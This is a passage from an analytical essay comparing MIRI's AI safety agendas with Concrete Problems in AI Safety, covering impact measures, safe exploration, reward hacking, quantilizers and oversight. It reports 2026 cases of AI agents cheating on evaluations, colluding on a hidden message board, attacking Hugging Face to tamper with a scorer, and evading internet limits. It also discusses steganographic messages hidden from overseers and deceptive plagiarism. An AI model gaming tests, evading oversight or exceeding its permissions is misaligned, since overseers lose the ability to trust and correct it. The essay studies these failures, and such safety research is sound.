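Some readers of the 2012 post thought such a penalty would make a powerful system more dangerous. Small disturbances grow, so an AI's presence will change the course of events, and an AI penalised for that change has a reason to reverse it. One commenter imagined a system that answers a question with "YES". The answer makes its user sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The system then breaks out and destroys Florida itself, imitating the hurricane as closely as it can.

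Another commenter replied that the AI can always do nothing. If its goal is worth at most 1 point, it will never accept a penalty above 1, so the designers only need a measure that always penalizes drastic action by more than 1. The penalty also depends on what the AI expects, and it can't foresee which sneeze will stop a hurricane. This seems a good answer to the Florida case. But the designers would have a lot to get right, because the penalty must exceed the goal's value for every drastic plan, including plans they haven't thought of.

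Armstrong found a loophole of that sort himself. In *High impact from low impact*, a 2015 post, he imagined using two low-impact AIs to aim a laser at an asteroid. One supplies the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, each assuming that the other's signal will be scrambled. Each expects the laser to miss, so each gives the right answer, and together they destroy the asteroid. But either AI could also build a second agent that behaves well if the other AI's signal is scrambled and wildly if it isn't. Since neither signal is actually scrambled, that agent would behave wildly.

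Taylor and colleagues gave the example of a system that responds to an impact penalty by devoting all its resources to keeping bystanders from noticing it. A cleaning robot is unlikely to find such a plan. A penalty that roughly tracks damage is probably good enough for the robot, since the penalty only has to rank a few ordinary ways of crossing a room. An agent that searches widely will tend to find plans whose penalty doesn't match the damage they do, so success with the robot is weak evidence that the penalty would work for that agent. A stricter penalty can also keep people from using what the AI produces. Armstrong's 2013 post sealed the AI inside a cloud of antimatter, and a reader pointed out that nobody could get at the paper clip either.

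### Later tests in small worlds

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind built the kind of toy experiment that Amodei and colleagues had asked for. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, they tested penalties in *gridworlds*, simulated rooms made of a few squares. They began with the simplest measure of deviation, whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. That measure gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

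Krakovna and colleagues instead proposed *relative reachability*. This measure calculates how much less reachable each possible state is than it would have been from the baseline, then averages the reductions. Suppose a room contains many vases, each either intact or permanently broken. Breaking one puts half of all the arrangements out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking two gives a penalty of 0.75, and breaking three gives 0.875. Breaking a hundred vases is therefore penalized more than breaking one, but from the tenth vase on, each breakage adds less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggested that later versions should give some states more weight than others.

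They also changed the baseline, because comparing the world with one in which the agent never acts can reward the agent for undoing its own work. In one of their gridworlds, a vase is about to fall off the end of a conveyor belt, and the agent earns 50 points for rescuing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the agent can collect its reward and then escape further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt. The *stepwise* baseline instead compares the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if it had skipped that action. This penalizes each change only once, so the agent can't avoid further penalties by reversing it. To catch delayed damage, the method also projects both cases forward, assuming the agent does nothing more.

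The agent trained for 10,000 episodes in each world, and Krakovna and colleagues averaged the results over 20 runs. A score of 1 means the best possible behaviour, and 0 means the behaviour the test was designed to expose. *Attainable utility* in the table is a related measure by Alexander Turner and colleagues.

| Gridworld | Behaviour that scores 0 | Score with no penalty | Penalties that failed |
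|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Taking a dish off a belt before a customer can eat it | 0.8 | Relative reachability and attainable utility, with the initial-state baseline |
| Vase | Rescuing the vase, then putting it back on the belt | 0.98 | Most measures, with the passive baseline |
| Box | Pushing a box into a corner for good | 0 | Simple unreachability, with every baseline |

Relative reachability and attainable utility passed all three tests with the stepwise baseline. But in the sushi and vase worlds, an agent with no penalty did well, so the bad behaviour there came from the penalties. In another test, some penalties that counted only losses led the agent to disable its off switch.

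These experiments are better evidence about which designs fail than about whether any design works. Krakovna and colleagues chose the size of each penalty by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on a measure of what the designers really wanted. Someone building an office robot has no such measure. The agent also had a perfect simulator for the effects of doing nothing, and the exact method needs the reachability of every state from every other, which is impractical outside a gridworld. Even the stepwise baseline has trouble when doing nothing is harmful. For a car on a winding road, doing nothing always means a crash, so the system is not penalized for spilling the passenger's coffee. Krakovna and colleagues did not claim a complete solution, and called avoiding these failures a bare minimum.

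Turner first proposed his measure, under the name TurnTrout, in the 2018 blog post *Towards a new impact measure*, and developed it with colleagues in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). It measures how well the agent could still achieve each of a set of auxiliary goals, which are reward functions the agent isn't pursuing. The penalty for an action is the total change in those values, gains as well as losses, compared with a baseline action. An agent that breaks the vase becomes less able to achieve any goal that needs an intact vase. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) repeats Turner's most surprising finding, that the method produced cautious and effective behaviour even when the auxiliary goals were random. Designers may therefore be able to protect some of what people value without knowing what it is. This evidence comes from gridworlds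 too, and none of these simple agents could have built a second agent or hidden from a bystander.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces Turner's auxiliary goals with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the strength of the penalty while the system runs. This provides a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes and removes the need to guess β in advance.

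In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs. This rate doesn't measure impact, since an agent can act without permission and change very little, or do great damage within its permissions. Reducing it is a natural goal for current systems, but a low rate would not have satisfied Taylor and colleagues. In 2016 they rejected a related statistical method for a neighbouring problem because being right 95 per cent of the time is no help when a single error could be disastrous.

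### Learning without dangerous trials

A learning agent has to try actions that look worse than the best one it knows, or it will never find anything better. A common method is to occasionally pick an action at random. In a video game the worst result is a lost life, but a robot helicopter that does this can crash. Engineers usually guard against this with a rule, such as making the helicopter climb whenever it gets too low. Such rules work when the dangers are few and the engineers know them all, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid.

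Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration "arguably the most studied" of their five problems. One group of existing methods they describe, *risk-sensitive criteria*, changes what the agent maximises. Suppose one way of mopping earns 5 points every time, and another earns 10 points in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 400 in the other. The risky method has the higher average, 5.9, so an ordinary reinforcement learner would choose it. An agent that maximises its worst result would choose the safe method, and so would one that must keep the chance of a large loss below one in a thousand. Other criteria penalise variance. All of these methods depend on an estimate of how bad an untried action might be and, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, they protect only what the reward function counts.

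*Bounded exploration* lets the agent try anything within a region where even the worst action does limited harm or can be reversed. A quadcopter high above the ground can experiment freely because somebody has time to rescue it. If the agent has a model of its surroundings, it can check whether an action would take it outside the region. Some of these methods require that the agent can always return to where it started. This reintroduces the initial-state baseline, which gives the agent reasons to interfere with other people.

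A *trusted policy* is one that designers already know to be safe. The agent may try an action only if the trusted policy could recover from the result. An agent flying an aircraft, for example, may dive as long as the trusted policy can pull out in time. Designers can also reduce the need for trials by giving the agent expert demonstrations, letting it practise in simulation, or having it check risky actions with a person, though people may respond too slowly or receive too many requests.

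### Why MIRI had no entry for it

Neither of MIRI's lists has a heading for safe exploration, which seems odd because MIRI was concerned with systems whose first serious failure might be impossible to recover from. Learning by trial and error is more dangerous with such a system than with a helicopter.

In choosing topics, Taylor and colleagues preferred "broader and less well-explored topics" and spent less time on areas with existing research programmes. Safe exploration had one of the largest of these programmes. In her talk, Taylor used safe exploration as her example of what the Concrete Problems agenda was for. She called it relatively easy to study in current systems and thought it would probably matter for more capable ones too. On this account, MIRI left the problem to others without dismissing it.

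MIRI's agenda also covers part of the problem under another name. A system that detects when its training leaves a question open can ask a person instead of finding out by trial. Taylor and colleagues discuss a method that does this and, under certain conditions, makes no critical errors. The published version of Taylor's talk also refers readers to her work with Ryan Carey on learning in the presence of catastrophes. A highly capable system might also need fewer blind trials. Amodei and colleagues make a similar point when they ask whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book.

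These reasons only partly justify the omission. The guarantee that Taylor and colleagues wanted was that "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes", which doesn't cover mistakes made during that period. Asking a person helps only if the system recognises that it should ask and the person knows the answer. The established methods need a safe region or a trusted policy, and it is unclear who could supply either for a system that knows more than its designers. In 2016 that question was broad and little explored, so it belonged on the list by MIRI's own criterion.

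Ten years later, AI companies stopped some of their training because of their agents' actions. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, after its agents attacked another company's systems during a test in July. The same month, Anthropic said it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped a training run in which an agent had got around limits on its internet access, and then paused other work on its most capable models. The September case is the closest to what Amodei and colleagues meant by harmful exploration, because the agent was still in training. OpenAI could intervene because it noticed in time and the damage was not permanent. MIRI had doubted that either condition would hold for much more capable systems.

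## Reward hacking and the specification of goals

A system hacks its reward by exploiting what its objective function counts. This differs from a side effect, which is damage to something the function leaves out. For example, a robot that earns a point for each mess it clears may make messes so it can clear them, like the vacuum cleaner in the FLI priorities document.

Amodei and colleagues cite an experiment in which a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds designs by mutation and selection, had to produce an oscillating circuit but instead produced a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. This is one of their many examples of reward hacking, which come from so many fields that the problem looks general. Soares and Fallenstein cite the same experiment and point out that the algorithm would not have found this solution on a simulated circuit board with only the features that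 seemed relevant. They conclude that testing is not enough, and that designers also need a formal understanding of the problem a system is meant to solve.

### Six sources of reward hacking

Amodei and colleagues trace reward hacking to six general causes that researchers could study, rather than treating each bad objective function as one designer's mistake.

*Partially observed goals.* A robot that judges whether an office is clean only through its camera can earn full reward by switching the camera off. In theory, designers can always write a reward in terms of actions and observations that is equivalent to the true goal. Here, that reward would have to keep counting the messes the robot had already seen, since they were still there. Amodei and colleagues thought that rewards that depend on such long histories would often be too hard to use.

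Complicated systems are more open to reward hacking because longer programs have more bugs, and an agent can exploit any bug that affects its reward. Even the video game Super Mario has bugs that, in principle, let a player run arbitrary code from inside the game.

*Abstract rewards.* Whether an office is "clean" is an abstract question, and designers may have to train a neural network to answer it. Such networks make odd mistakes. In the talk that MIRI posted in 2017, Jessica Taylor described a classifier that labelled a picture a panda with 57 per cent confidence, then a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence after researchers had altered the picture very slightly. An agent that searches for whatever its network scores highest may find a similar mistake, such as an office that the network scores as clean but isn't.

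Under Goodhart's law, a good measure of performance can stop being one when it becomes the target. For example, designers may notice that a robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and reward it for using bleach. Suppose it earns a point per 100 millilitres. Cleaning six rooms in an hour uses 600 millilitres and earns 6 points, while pouring a five-litre bottle down the drain takes a minute and earns 50.

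Feedback loops are another case of Goodhart's law, in which the measure amplifies itself. An advertising system that prints popular adverts in larger type makes them even more popular. An advert that gets a few lucky clicks on its first day can then dominate the page permanently, although the designers only wanted to find out which adverts were useful.

*Environmental embedding.* A physical device, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute the reward, and an agent with enough freedom of action can tamper with it. Researchers call this tampering *wireheading*. Amodei and colleagues worried about it most where a person supplies the reward, because the agent then has a reason to coerce or harm that person.

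In 2016 these failures usually did little harm. Engineers could, for example, replace a broken advertising system after losing some revenue. Amodei and colleagues expected the problem to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. They also expected it to be more serious in agents that act over long periods, because an agent that has found an easy source of reward has no reason to stop using it.

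### Ten remedies and their limits

Amodei and colleagues propose ten remedies, which they call preliminary. Several make the reward harder to exploit. Designers could combine two rewards, such as a camera's count of messes and a staff rating, and score the robot by the lower one. The robot would then gain nothing by closing its eyes, but it could still sweep the dirt under a rug, hidden from both the camera and the staff. Capping the reward makes extreme gambles less attractive but doesn't stop a robot from closing its eyes to reach the cap. Training the network on deliberately misleading examples helps only against examples of that kind.

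Other remedies would keep the agent from interfering with how its reward is produced. Designers could train the reward function in advance and then freeze it so that the agent cannot change it, but then they could not correct it later. They could use adversarial training to blind the agent to that process. Or they could try to make the agent indifferent to certain variables, so that it pursues reward without trying to change the reward function or manipulate people. They would then have to be sure they had chosen the right variables.

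With *model lookahead*, an agent that plans ahead receives reward based on the future it predicts. Designers can therefore penalise a robot for planning to rewire its reward sensor while the original reward function is still in place. Once the robot has rewired the sensor, they can no longer correct it, because the sensor gives high reward whatever the robot does. Amodei and colleagues compare this with a person who would enjoy an addictive drug after taking it but doesn't want to become an addict.

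The reward function could also be an agent that looks for situations that the first agent scores highly but people score badly. This works only if the checking agent is more capable than the first, in a sense that Amodei and colleagues call "somewhat subtle". The last two remedies are closer to ordinary security engineering. Engineers can verify the code and isolate the agent from its reward signal, though they won't catch every bug. They can also plant *trip wires*, weaknesses that a well-behaved agent would leave alone, and stop any agent that exploits one, but a sufficiently capable agent may recognise the trap and do something less obvious.

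Amodei and colleagues recommend experiments with more realistic versions of the *delusion box*, a device in a simulated world that lets an agent distort its own perceptions. A good learning method would make the agent ignore the box and do the task.

### What to put in the objective

An agent that never hacked its reward would still need the right goal, a problem MIRI's 2014 agenda covers under "value specification". Soares and Fallenstein imagine a superintelligent system that cures cancer by stealing resources, kidnapping test subjects and building robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere. Its designers meant "cure cancer without doing anything bad", but they could not fully specify what counts as bad.

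Making the system more intelligent would not solve this, because it could work out what its designers meant without adopting that as its goal. People know that sex evolved for reproduction, and they still use contraceptives. Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted systems that learn what to value from examples and also adopt those values as their own goals. But the examples can mislead the system. If a training set labels happy people as good and suffering people as bad, the simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things should look happy, and the system may build animatronic dolls.

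Even a goal as simple as making diamond poses a further difficulty. Designers can define diamond by its atomic structure, but the system's model of the world may not be written in terms of atoms, so something has to identify what in the model corresponds to diamond. Soares and Fallenstein call this problem *ontology identification*. The FLI survey's example of an AI that finds its world contains no souls is a specific case of it.

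Concrete Problems has no counterpart to this part of MIRI's list. It defines an accident in terms of a task the designer already had in mind, and examines why the system did something else. The omission seems reasonable for an office robot, whose owners know roughly what they want, but much less reasonable for a system with wide freedom to act.

### Goals about the world

The topic closest to reward hacking in MIRI's machine-learning agenda is "generalizable environmental goals", which are goals about the world rather than sensory data. Arbital's *Environmental goals* gives the example of an agent that should put an apricot on a plate but receives only a video feed and a signal from an observer with a button.

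Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system trained to put a sandwich in a room. It learns from a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when there is food in the room. The system could put a sandwich there, or it could hold a photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera, put a rock of the right weight on the scale and trick the person into pressing the button. Both outcomes fit the training data. Designers could add sensors, but Taylor and colleagues thought this was unlikely to work for highly capable systems. This puts them at odds with Concrete Problems, which proposes combining several rewards but acknowledges the same weakness.

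They suggest having the system describe each state of the world by a short list of numbers, chosen so that the list predicts what the system would observe after any further action. A person puts a real sandwich in the room once, and the system then values states whose numbers are close to those of that state. States A and B look the same now, but moving the camera would reveal a photograph only in B. Their numbers should therefore differ, and the system should prefer A.

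This fails if the system plugs its own inputs into a delusion box (state C), because the box can imitate A whatever the system does next. Taylor and colleagues proposed allowing the numbers to change only slowly. Suppose the system is 10 units from A just before it enters the box, and the numbers can move by at most 1 unit per step. On entering the box, the system is still at least 9 units from A, so it gains little. But the limit applies to each step, so a system that stayed in the box for ten steps might cover the whole distance. Taylor and colleagues claimed only that the idea was worth exploring.

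Other theorists had proposed replacing the reward with a utility function over states of the world. The agent treats its observations as evidence about that function, so it gains nothing by forging them. This resembles model lookahead, in which the agent also judges a plan by its present standards. According to *Stable Pointers to Value II*, putting the reward function inside the agent's planning in this way solves the "easy" problem of wireheading. For the hard problem, the post discusses agents that seek a person's approval for each action, which raises the question of whether to trust the agent's learned model of that person.

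Taylor and colleagues write that the entire reward hacking problem can be seen as a failure to specify suitable environmental goals. But they describe reward hacking as a system taking control of the mechanism that dispenses reward, which is only one of the six sources of the problem in Concrete Problems, and their claim is weaker for the other five.

| Source in Concrete Problems | Would a goal about the world remove it? | Nearest topic in MIRI's agendas |
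|---|---|---|
| Partially observed goals | Yes, because closing its eyes doesn't clean the office | Environmental goals |
| Environmental embedding | Yes, because changing the sensor doesn't change the office | Environmental goals |
| Complicated systems | Partly, because the code that evaluates the goal can have bugs too | No separate heading |
| Abstract rewards | No, because the system may still have a faulty concept of "clean" | Conservative concepts |
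| Goodhart's law | No, because the bleach really does go down the drain | Value specification; mild optimisation |
| Feedback loops | No, because the clicks are real | Value specification |

The bleach example shows the gap most clearly. "Use a lot of bleach" is already a goal about the world, and an agent that pursues it faithfully will still empty the bottle. The claim holds only if the goal is "suitable", and choosing a suitable goal involves the whole problem of value specification.

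MIRI discusses abstract rewards under the heading *conservative concepts*. After seeing 10,000 screwdrivers, a system should make a fairly average one, even if a tiny one would be cheaper to make and might still count as a screwdriver. Taylor et al. and Amodei et al. both considered training on misleading examples as a solution and found it insufficient.

### Quantilizers

If designers can't be sure that an objective is right, they might build an agent that pursues it less hard, which Taylor and colleagues call *mild optimization*. Limiting the goal doesn't make an agent pursue it less hard, because a system told to make only 1,000 paper clips may use every resource it has to make sure that it has made 1,000. A cap on reward gives limited protection for the same reason.

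Letting the agent accept any plan that is good enough is also insufficient. If it needs a 99.9 per cent chance of making at least 1,234,567 paper clips, the first plan it considers may be to make as many as physically possible, and it would accept that plan because it meets the requirement.

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* is an agent that starts from a distribution of actions its designers trust, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If there are 1,000 equally likely ways for a person to clean the office and q is 1 per cent, the agent picks one of the best ten. The probability of each of those ten rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, a hundredfold increase.

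No action's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/q. If γ(a) is the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) is the harm it does, then Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q, and so

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)·c(a), provided that c(a) is never negative.

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be under the trusted distribution. If q is 1 per cent and a person would commit a harmful act one time in a million, a quantilizer would commit it at most one time in 10,000. A maximising agent would commit it every time if the act scored highest. According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way.

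A quantilizer would handle the bleach example fairly well, since people seldom empty whole bottles down the drain. LessWrong's *Quantilization* lists a January 2016 post in which Taylor presents the idea as a way to avoid Goodhart's law. None of the ten remedies in *Concrete Problems* works this way, so MIRI's list adds something of practical interest here.

The guarantee holds only if the trusted distribution is safe. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) gives a reason to expect this. A teacher may forget to mention some possible failures, but shouldn't leave out mistakes he often makes himself. The harm must also never turn into an unlisted benefit. Otherwise great benefits could cancel great harms in the average, and a low average would no longer limit the damage.

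The bound also covers only a single choice. Suppose a disaster takes three steps, and a person would take each one time in a hundred. A person would then complete all three one time in a million. A quantilizer with q at 1 per cent that chooses afresh at each step may take all three with certainty, if each step ranks in the top hundredth when it chooses. The bound for the three choices together is a million times the original risk (100 × 100 × 100). MIRI acknowledged that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they choose repeatedly. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but assumes a form of independence between the costs.

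Taylor and colleagues thought the main problem with quantilizers was finding a distribution of actions that is both safe and useful. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of that distribution, so it can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it was originally. If only one in a billion of the plans a person might produce would cure cancer, q has to be about one in a billion before the quantilizer is likely to pick one. The limit then no longer constrains an act with a probability of one in a million, since a billion times one in a million is more than 1. Quantilizers suit tasks that people can almost do already. LessWrong describes them as more of a theoretical tool than a design that anyone could build.

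### Cheating on tests in 2026

In June, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to learn about tests it was not supposed to see.

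METR usually counts these attempts as failures, which gave an estimated horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. The estimate therefore varied more than twentyfold depending on what counted as doing the task, and METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. METR also believed that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats.

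The second case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It happened while OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises with an automatic scorer. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated it for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack.

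Investigators who read the agents' written reasoning found that agents most often joined the break-in to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Some did want solutions to particular tasks, which early accounts, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, gave as the reason for the break-in. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what drives a model, but here it fits what the agents did, since many had already found a general way to cheat and were trying to make the results look legitimate.

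Neither case involved ordinary use by the public. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity in July. Most of the rest came from a model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal prototype not intended for release.

Concrete Problems describes the June case better. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows, which is close to the 2016 definition of reward hacking. The hidden tests and source code fall under "complicated systems", one of the sources of reward hacking that the paper lists. Its prediction that such behaviour would become more common in more complex environments has held up, and so has its assumption that researchers could study the problem in existing systems.

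MIRI's two agendas come closer than Concrete Problems to describing the July episode. Soares and Fallenstein warned that agents built to maximise a reward signal would look for ways to seize control of it, and that punishing them for trying would teach them to deceive their programmers. Taylor and colleagues worried about a system that fools all its sensors at once. An agent that studies its scorer to disguise a cheat is more like that system than like the robot in Concrete Problems that closes its eyes. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls the episode an extended form of reward hacking. The broad definition in Concrete Problems covers it, but the paper's examples would not have led anyone to expect it.

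MIRI was mostly thinking of systems much more capable than the OpenAI agents that cheated on their evaluations. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that investigators found the agents had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers". Many of the agents' attempts to disguise the cheating were based on a mistaken belief about what the scorer would reject.

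Both lists also fit these cases imperfectly in one respect. A test doesn't train the model that takes it, so GPT-5.6 Sol received no reward, in the technical sense, for a high score. The habit presumably came from training. How such habits carry over, sometimes into other kinds of misbehaviour, is a question about learned goals.

An environmental goal might have removed the agents' interest in the scorer, but someone would still have had to specify which means of solving the exercises the testers permitted. Mild optimisation fits the July case better. According to Fortune, 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were related to the hardest 22 per cent of exercises. A person who can't solve an exercise usually gives up, and an agent that imitated people closely enough would probably have given up too. But the July agents made a great many decisions over several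 days, and an ordinary quantilizer's guarantee doesn't hold in that situation.

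## Oversight when evaluation is costly or the overseer knows less

Many rewards that an agent can exploit are quick substitutes for a judgement that people could make if they had the time. Amodei and colleagues use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of training an agent when people lack that time. The designers of the cleaning robot might really care about how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours inspecting the office for every training example, so the designers use quicker checks, such as whether the user looks happy on walking in or whether any dirt is visible. These checks miss what a careful inspection would catch, which makes side effects and reward hacking worse.

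In *Transcript* (Conn, 2016), Amodei said that nobody would buy a cleaning robot that always asked before throwing something away. He wanted a robot that asks the first couple of times and then predicts the answers from cues such as where people leave their things.

### Too few evaluations

Amodei and colleagues' main proposed framework is *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes (complete attempts at a task), but its designers still judge it on the reward from all of them. The episodes with visible rewards may be random. In the version they consider most interesting, the agent requests the reward where it would learn most from it, and tries to keep both its requests and its training time low.

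Suppose an agent practises balancing a pole for 1,000 episodes and sees its reward on 100 of them. The simplest method ignores the other 900, so the agent may need about ten times as much practice as usual. Amodei and colleagues treat this as the baseline. A better method trains a model on the 100 scored episodes to predict the reward from what happened, then uses the predicted rewards for the other 900, giving less weight to uncertain predictions. The agent can also use all 1,000 episodes to learn how the pole moves when pushed, since that doesn't require seeing the reward.

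Amodei and colleagues suggest starting with simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole or swinging up a pendulum. Researchers would show the agent its reward on a random 10 per cent of episodes and check whether it learns nearly as quickly as if it saw every reward. Amodei and colleagues thought success "quite likely" because the rewards in these tasks are so simple. Atari games would come next. An agent might learn a game by asking for the reward at a few well-chosen moments, such as when an enemy ship blew up, or from the score on the screen. Researchers could make the test harder by letting the agent change the displayed score without changing the real one. After that, people could supply the rewards themselves for a walking robot or an industrial process.

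An office robot would need to learn a series of proxies. It might learn that a user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a detailed inspection, and later that visible dirt predicts the answer. It would also need to learn when each proxy stops working. Amodei and colleagues argue that such a robot would not hide a mess under the rug, because the user's reaction would then no longer predict the real reward. This argument depends on the rare inspections being reliable, because the robot would have no reason to avoid hiding messes under the rug if inspectors never looked there.

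Another approach, *distant supervision*, gives a system information about its decisions in aggregate, or rough hints, instead of verdicts on single decisions. Someone training a language system might tell it that sentences contain at least one noun on average, or write rules that each label thousands of examples imperfectly. These methods were developed for examples that are independent of one another, so researchers would have to adapt them for agents, whose actions affect what they see next.

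In *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, a top-level agent makes a few abstract decisions and delegates the work to sub-agents, which may delegate it further. Each agent rewards the ones below it for completing their part. If the top-level agent makes five decisions a day, such as which floor to clean first, a person has only five decisions to judge, even if the robots below make 50,000 movements. Amodei and colleagues called this approach particularly promising. But each level of delegation creates a new oversight problem because, as they also noted, a sub-agent may do things that don't serve the top-level agent's goals, just as the top-level agent may do things that don't serve a person's.

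### An overseer who knows less

All these methods assume that an evaluation is correct when it comes. MIRI's machine-learning agenda covers cases where it may be wrong under *informed oversight*, the problem of training a system to act in ways that help an overseer assess it accurately. Taylor and colleagues distinguish this from scalable oversight, where feedback is hard to obtain. In informed oversight, feedback may be easy to obtain, but the system is complex and may deceive the overseer.

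Their main example is a system that writes novels for a human reader to score. Even a system much less intelligent than the reader could get away with plagiarism by copying a novel and rewriting the sentences so that a text search won't find the source. A reader with both books would easily see the copying, but only the system knows which book it copied.

Suppose the system's original novels score 7 points on average, and a disguised copy of a good novel scores 9 if the reader doesn't recognise it and 0 if the reader does. If the reader recognises one copy in ten, copying averages 8.1 points, so the system learns to copy. Having the same reader score every novel instead of one in ten doesn't help, because copying still averages 8.1 points, and the system will probably learn to do it sooner. Original writing scores higher on average only if the reader catches more than two copies in nine.

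*Informed oversight*, by Jessica Taylor (writing as jessicat, 2016), stated the problem more formally. A weak agent A chooses an action y, and a smarter overseer B rewards it with B(y), B's estimate of the action's true value U(y). Maximising B(y) is equivalent to maximising U(y) only if A cannot foresee errors in the estimate. But A may have had thoughts in choosing y that B never had. In one of Taylor's examples, A solves a Sudoku puzzle and hands over part of its solution. B can also solve the puzzle, but most of its solutions don't match A's part, so B can't tell whether that part belongs to a full solution.

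Unlimited time would help in some of these cases. A reader who could compare the novel with every book ever published would find the source. Taylor and colleagues also describe a system that draws cats and may hide an encrypted message in the picture's lowest-order bits, which should be random. Without the recipient's private key, the overseer has no effective way to tell the message from random bits. In MIRI's written version of her talk, Taylor suggested that hiding a message might take polynomial time and finding it exponential time, so each small increase in the problem's size could multiply the overseer's work while the system's work grew much more slowly.

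The system could address this by producing a report along with each action. The novelist would list the works it had drawn on, and the reader would then need to check only those. The report should be informative even when it lowers the novel's score, so training has to reward honest reporting as well as good writing. Taylor and colleagues did not know what form such a report should take in general, since it would also have to reveal offences that the overseer hadn't thought of.

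Taylor's other suggestion was to let the overseer see the agent's thought processes. The overseer would then have all the information the agent had, but would also need to understand how the agent thinks. Taylor and colleagues surveyed work on making neural networks more transparent and called it a good first step. None of that work dealt with systems capable enough to manipulate the people supervising them.

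### Imitating a person

*Robust human imitation* avoids the need to score the results of an action. The system's goal is to do what a trusted person would do if given some time to think. In the version that Taylor and colleagues propose for study, the system has one person's answers to many questions and must answer new questions as that person would. They want a statistical guarantee that it will eventually do this reliably.

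*Generative adversarial networks*, a method from 2014, are one way to train such a system. The imitator writes answers, a second system guesses whether the person or the imitator wrote each one, and the imitator learns to fool it. If the second system understands grammar but not content, the imitator learns to write grammatical nonsense. If it is less capable than the imitator, the imitator can do very unhuman things as long as they are too subtle for the second system to notice. Taylor asked in her talk how much smarter the second system would have to be. Imitation doesn't remove the problem of informed oversight, because the second system becomes an overseer that may know too little.

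The goal also needs careful wording, or the system might operate on the person's brain to find out what they would have done. Inverse reinforcement learning is another way to imitate a person. It infers their aims from their behaviour, but it assumes that people act to maximise a reward. Taylor and colleagues object that people are often "irrational, ill-informed, incompetent, and immoral".

Imitating a person imperfectly can also be worse than not imitating them at all. A clumsy robot that imitates someone stacking blocks quickly will drop them. It should stack them slowly, which the person never does. Christiano suggested in 2015 that people could do the task in a way the machine can copy.

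Taylor and colleagues doubted that imitation would work for tasks as hard as designing a new type of jet engine, because the system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be harder to learn than engineering. Large language models have since made imitation look more practical. Developers first train them to predict text that people wrote, which teaches them a great deal about difficult subjects. But developers usually add reinforcement learning afterwards, and neither kind of training provides the guarantee that Taylor and colleagues were looking for.

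### One author behind both lists

Paul Christiano influenced how both lists treat oversight. Amodei and colleagues write that their account of semi-supervised reinforcement learning draws heavily on an informal essay by one of them, from the online series in which Christiano published his work on AI control. Taylor and colleagues say that he strongly influenced their sections on informed oversight and human imitation. They cite six of his essays from the same series, dated September 2015 to April 2016, the last of which is "The Informed Oversight Problem".

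Taylor argued in her talk that researchers can be more confident when relatively independent approaches lead to similar conclusions. The two lists' agreement on oversight is weak evidence of that kind, since much of that agreement came from one person.

Another of Christiano's essays, *Human in the counterfactual loop*, contains early forms of both problems. In its scheme, whenever a system needs a human judgement, it consults a person with a probability of, say, 0.001 per cent. Either way, it predicts what the person would say if asked and acts on the prediction. A system that needed a million judgements a day would consult someone about ten times a day. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes the same scheme as labelling a random subset of the data.

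The essay claims that if the predictor is strong, any failure is either a prediction error or one that would also have happened with a person in charge. Better learning from few labels can reduce only the prediction errors, not the mistakes the person would also have made, such as approving a plagiarised novel. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Supervising AI Growth*, Christiano thought researchers had to learn to measure how well machines do what people want, even as the machines surpass human understanding.

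### Learning from human preferences

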